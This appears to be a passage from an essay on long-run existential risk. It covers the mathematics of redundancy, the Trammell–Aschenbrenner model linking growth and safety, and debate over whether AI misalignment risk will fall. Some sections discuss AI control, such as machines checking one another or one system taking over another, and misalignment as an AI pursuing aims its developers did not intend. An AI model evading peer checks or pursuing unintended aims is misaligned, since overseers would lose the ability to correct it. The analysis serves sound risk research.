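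A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* points out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic should apply to it. People can't track all the side effects of their technology either. But people have a reason to stop pollution that harms them, whereas machines that no longer depended on people might have no reason to stop pollution that harms people.

### Machines that check one another

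One reply to Ellen is that an AI system could split into several independent systems, each with a share of the resources, so that the others could stop any one that went wrong. Suppose there are five, each with a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and the others repair any failure before the next year. If a catastrophe requires three to fail in the same year, the yearly risk is about one in 100,000. With eleven systems, six of which would have to fail, the risk is about one in two billion.

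Ellen answers that the boundaries between such systems might not last. One system could take over part of another, so that their failures were no longer independent, or gain an advantage that the rest couldn't overcome. This is again the problem of common-cause failure, and a serious objection to the one-in-two-billion figure. Even without common-cause failure, the number of systems would have to keep growing, as with copies of stored data, for the group to have a chance of lasting forever.

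Another reply, which *AGI and Lock-in* defends in detail, is that error correction could be so reliable that nobody would expect a failure even over geological time. Ellen accepts that redundancy works for systems like aircraft software, where conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what to protect. But a learning system keeps acquiring abilities that its original safeguards weren't designed for. Finnveden and colleagues share this concern. So the error-correction argument is strong for hardware faults but much weaker for changes that come from learning.

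Critics also object that a culture can resist a material incentive for a very long time. India's Hindu majority, for example, has long refused to treat cows as an ordinary source of meat. Ellen replies that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a very short time in evolutionary terms, and that nearly every machine would have to show the same restraint. But not every machine would need to show it if the others could stop the few that didn't.

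### Buying safety with economic growth

Economists have asked the same question about civilisation. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society whose technology makes it richer but also more dangerous. Civilisation has a positive chance of never causing its own existential catastrophe only if the total risk over all time is finite.

In their main model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and society chooses what share x of this they actually do consume. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect new diseases. The yearly risk is

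δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and δ₀ is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the risk responds to technology and to the share consumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. This means that a society can reduce its risk by keeping consumption steady and spending all its additional wealth on safety. If β were no greater than α, consumption would have to fall toward zero to avoid catastrophe.

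A planner chooses x each year to maximise expected well-being, giving less weight to the distant future. In a poor society, extra consumption is valuable enough to justify accepting the dangers of new technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as pollution does in some models of economic growth.

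Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Value of γ | Yearly risk in the long run | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls as 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls by a fixed percentage each year | Above zero |

The planner weighs the benefit of 1% more consumption against the harm from the extra risk. If consumption is C, that benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ). When γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks as C grows, while the value of civilisation's future levels off because well-being has an upper limit. The planner therefore accepts less and less risk. When γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the acceptable risk stops falling.

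In one example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the risk today is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. These figures illustrate the model and are not a forecast.

In this example, safety comes slowly and requires people to give up much of their potential consumption. The model's formulas imply that the risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than 90% of the total risk comes after the peak. Consumption still grows by about 0.8% a year in the long run, but the share of potential consumption that people enjoy halves about every 58 years.

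### When faster progress is safer

Faster technological progress may make the yearly risk rise sooner, but it can lower the total risk by shortening the time a society spends at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, passing through it in 50 years instead of 100 cuts the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

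If technology stopped advancing, the risk would stay constant and catastrophe would be certain. Very slow growth has the same result in the main model. With the example's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for the total risk to be finite.

This argument assumes that safety keeps pace with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case where it doesn't. The yearly risk is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology and (1+t)² is safety, which improves on a fixed timetable. The chance of surviving forever is about 14% if technology grows as the square root of 1+t, but zero if it grows as (1+t)^1.5.

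The argument can also fail if the danger comes from introducing each new technology rather than from living with it afterwards. If each introduction carries a fixed risk, developing the same technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk, and leaving the most dangerous ones undeveloped reduces it. The economist Charles Jones has modelled the risk from AI this way. Whether faster progress in AI helps therefore depends largely on whether the main danger comes from releasing new systems or from living for a long time with inadequate safeguards.

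### Doubts that the risk will fall so far

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is at high risk now but will be much safer if it gets through this period. In 2022 he said that its supporters had mostly asserted it without defending it strongly. If the risk is high now, it must fall a great deal and stay low for humanity to have a long future.

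Thorstad also criticised the model in an earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current version withstands his criticism, because it gives a reason for the risk to fall even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. But the model shows what a wise planner would do, which is different from what governments and companies will do. A company that spends heavily on safety pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. The sacrifices must also keep growing forever, because the risk must never level off.

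Recent evidence about AI partly supports these doubts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one of the three threats it covers is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk is low.

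METR judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That gives no reason to expect the risk to fall as models improve, and the risk could well rise. Capabilities are also growing faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The risk would fall only if better safeguards reduced it faster than growing capabilities increased it.

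### Whether infinity matters

Ellen concedes that no machine can outlast the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left, and says that in practice the argument is about hundreds of years. Over any finite period, a system has a positive chance of survival as long as the risk at each step is below one, so the useful question is how large that chance is.

A system that is certain to fail eventually can be a much better choice than one that might last forever. Suppose one system has a constant risk of one in a billion a year, and another follows the earlier schedule of 1/(t+1)², which gives it a 45% chance of failing in the first ten years and an even chance of never failing. The first system is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of failing within a million years is only 0.1%, so it is the better choice for anyone planning over that period.

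Other dangers also limit how far ahead it is useful to plan. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. If the risk were at that limit every year, humanity would have about a 32% chance of lasting another million years, even with perfectly safe technology.

A safety claim is therefore more useful if it states a period and the total risk over that period. If nobody has set an end date, it still matters whether the risks per step have a finite sum.
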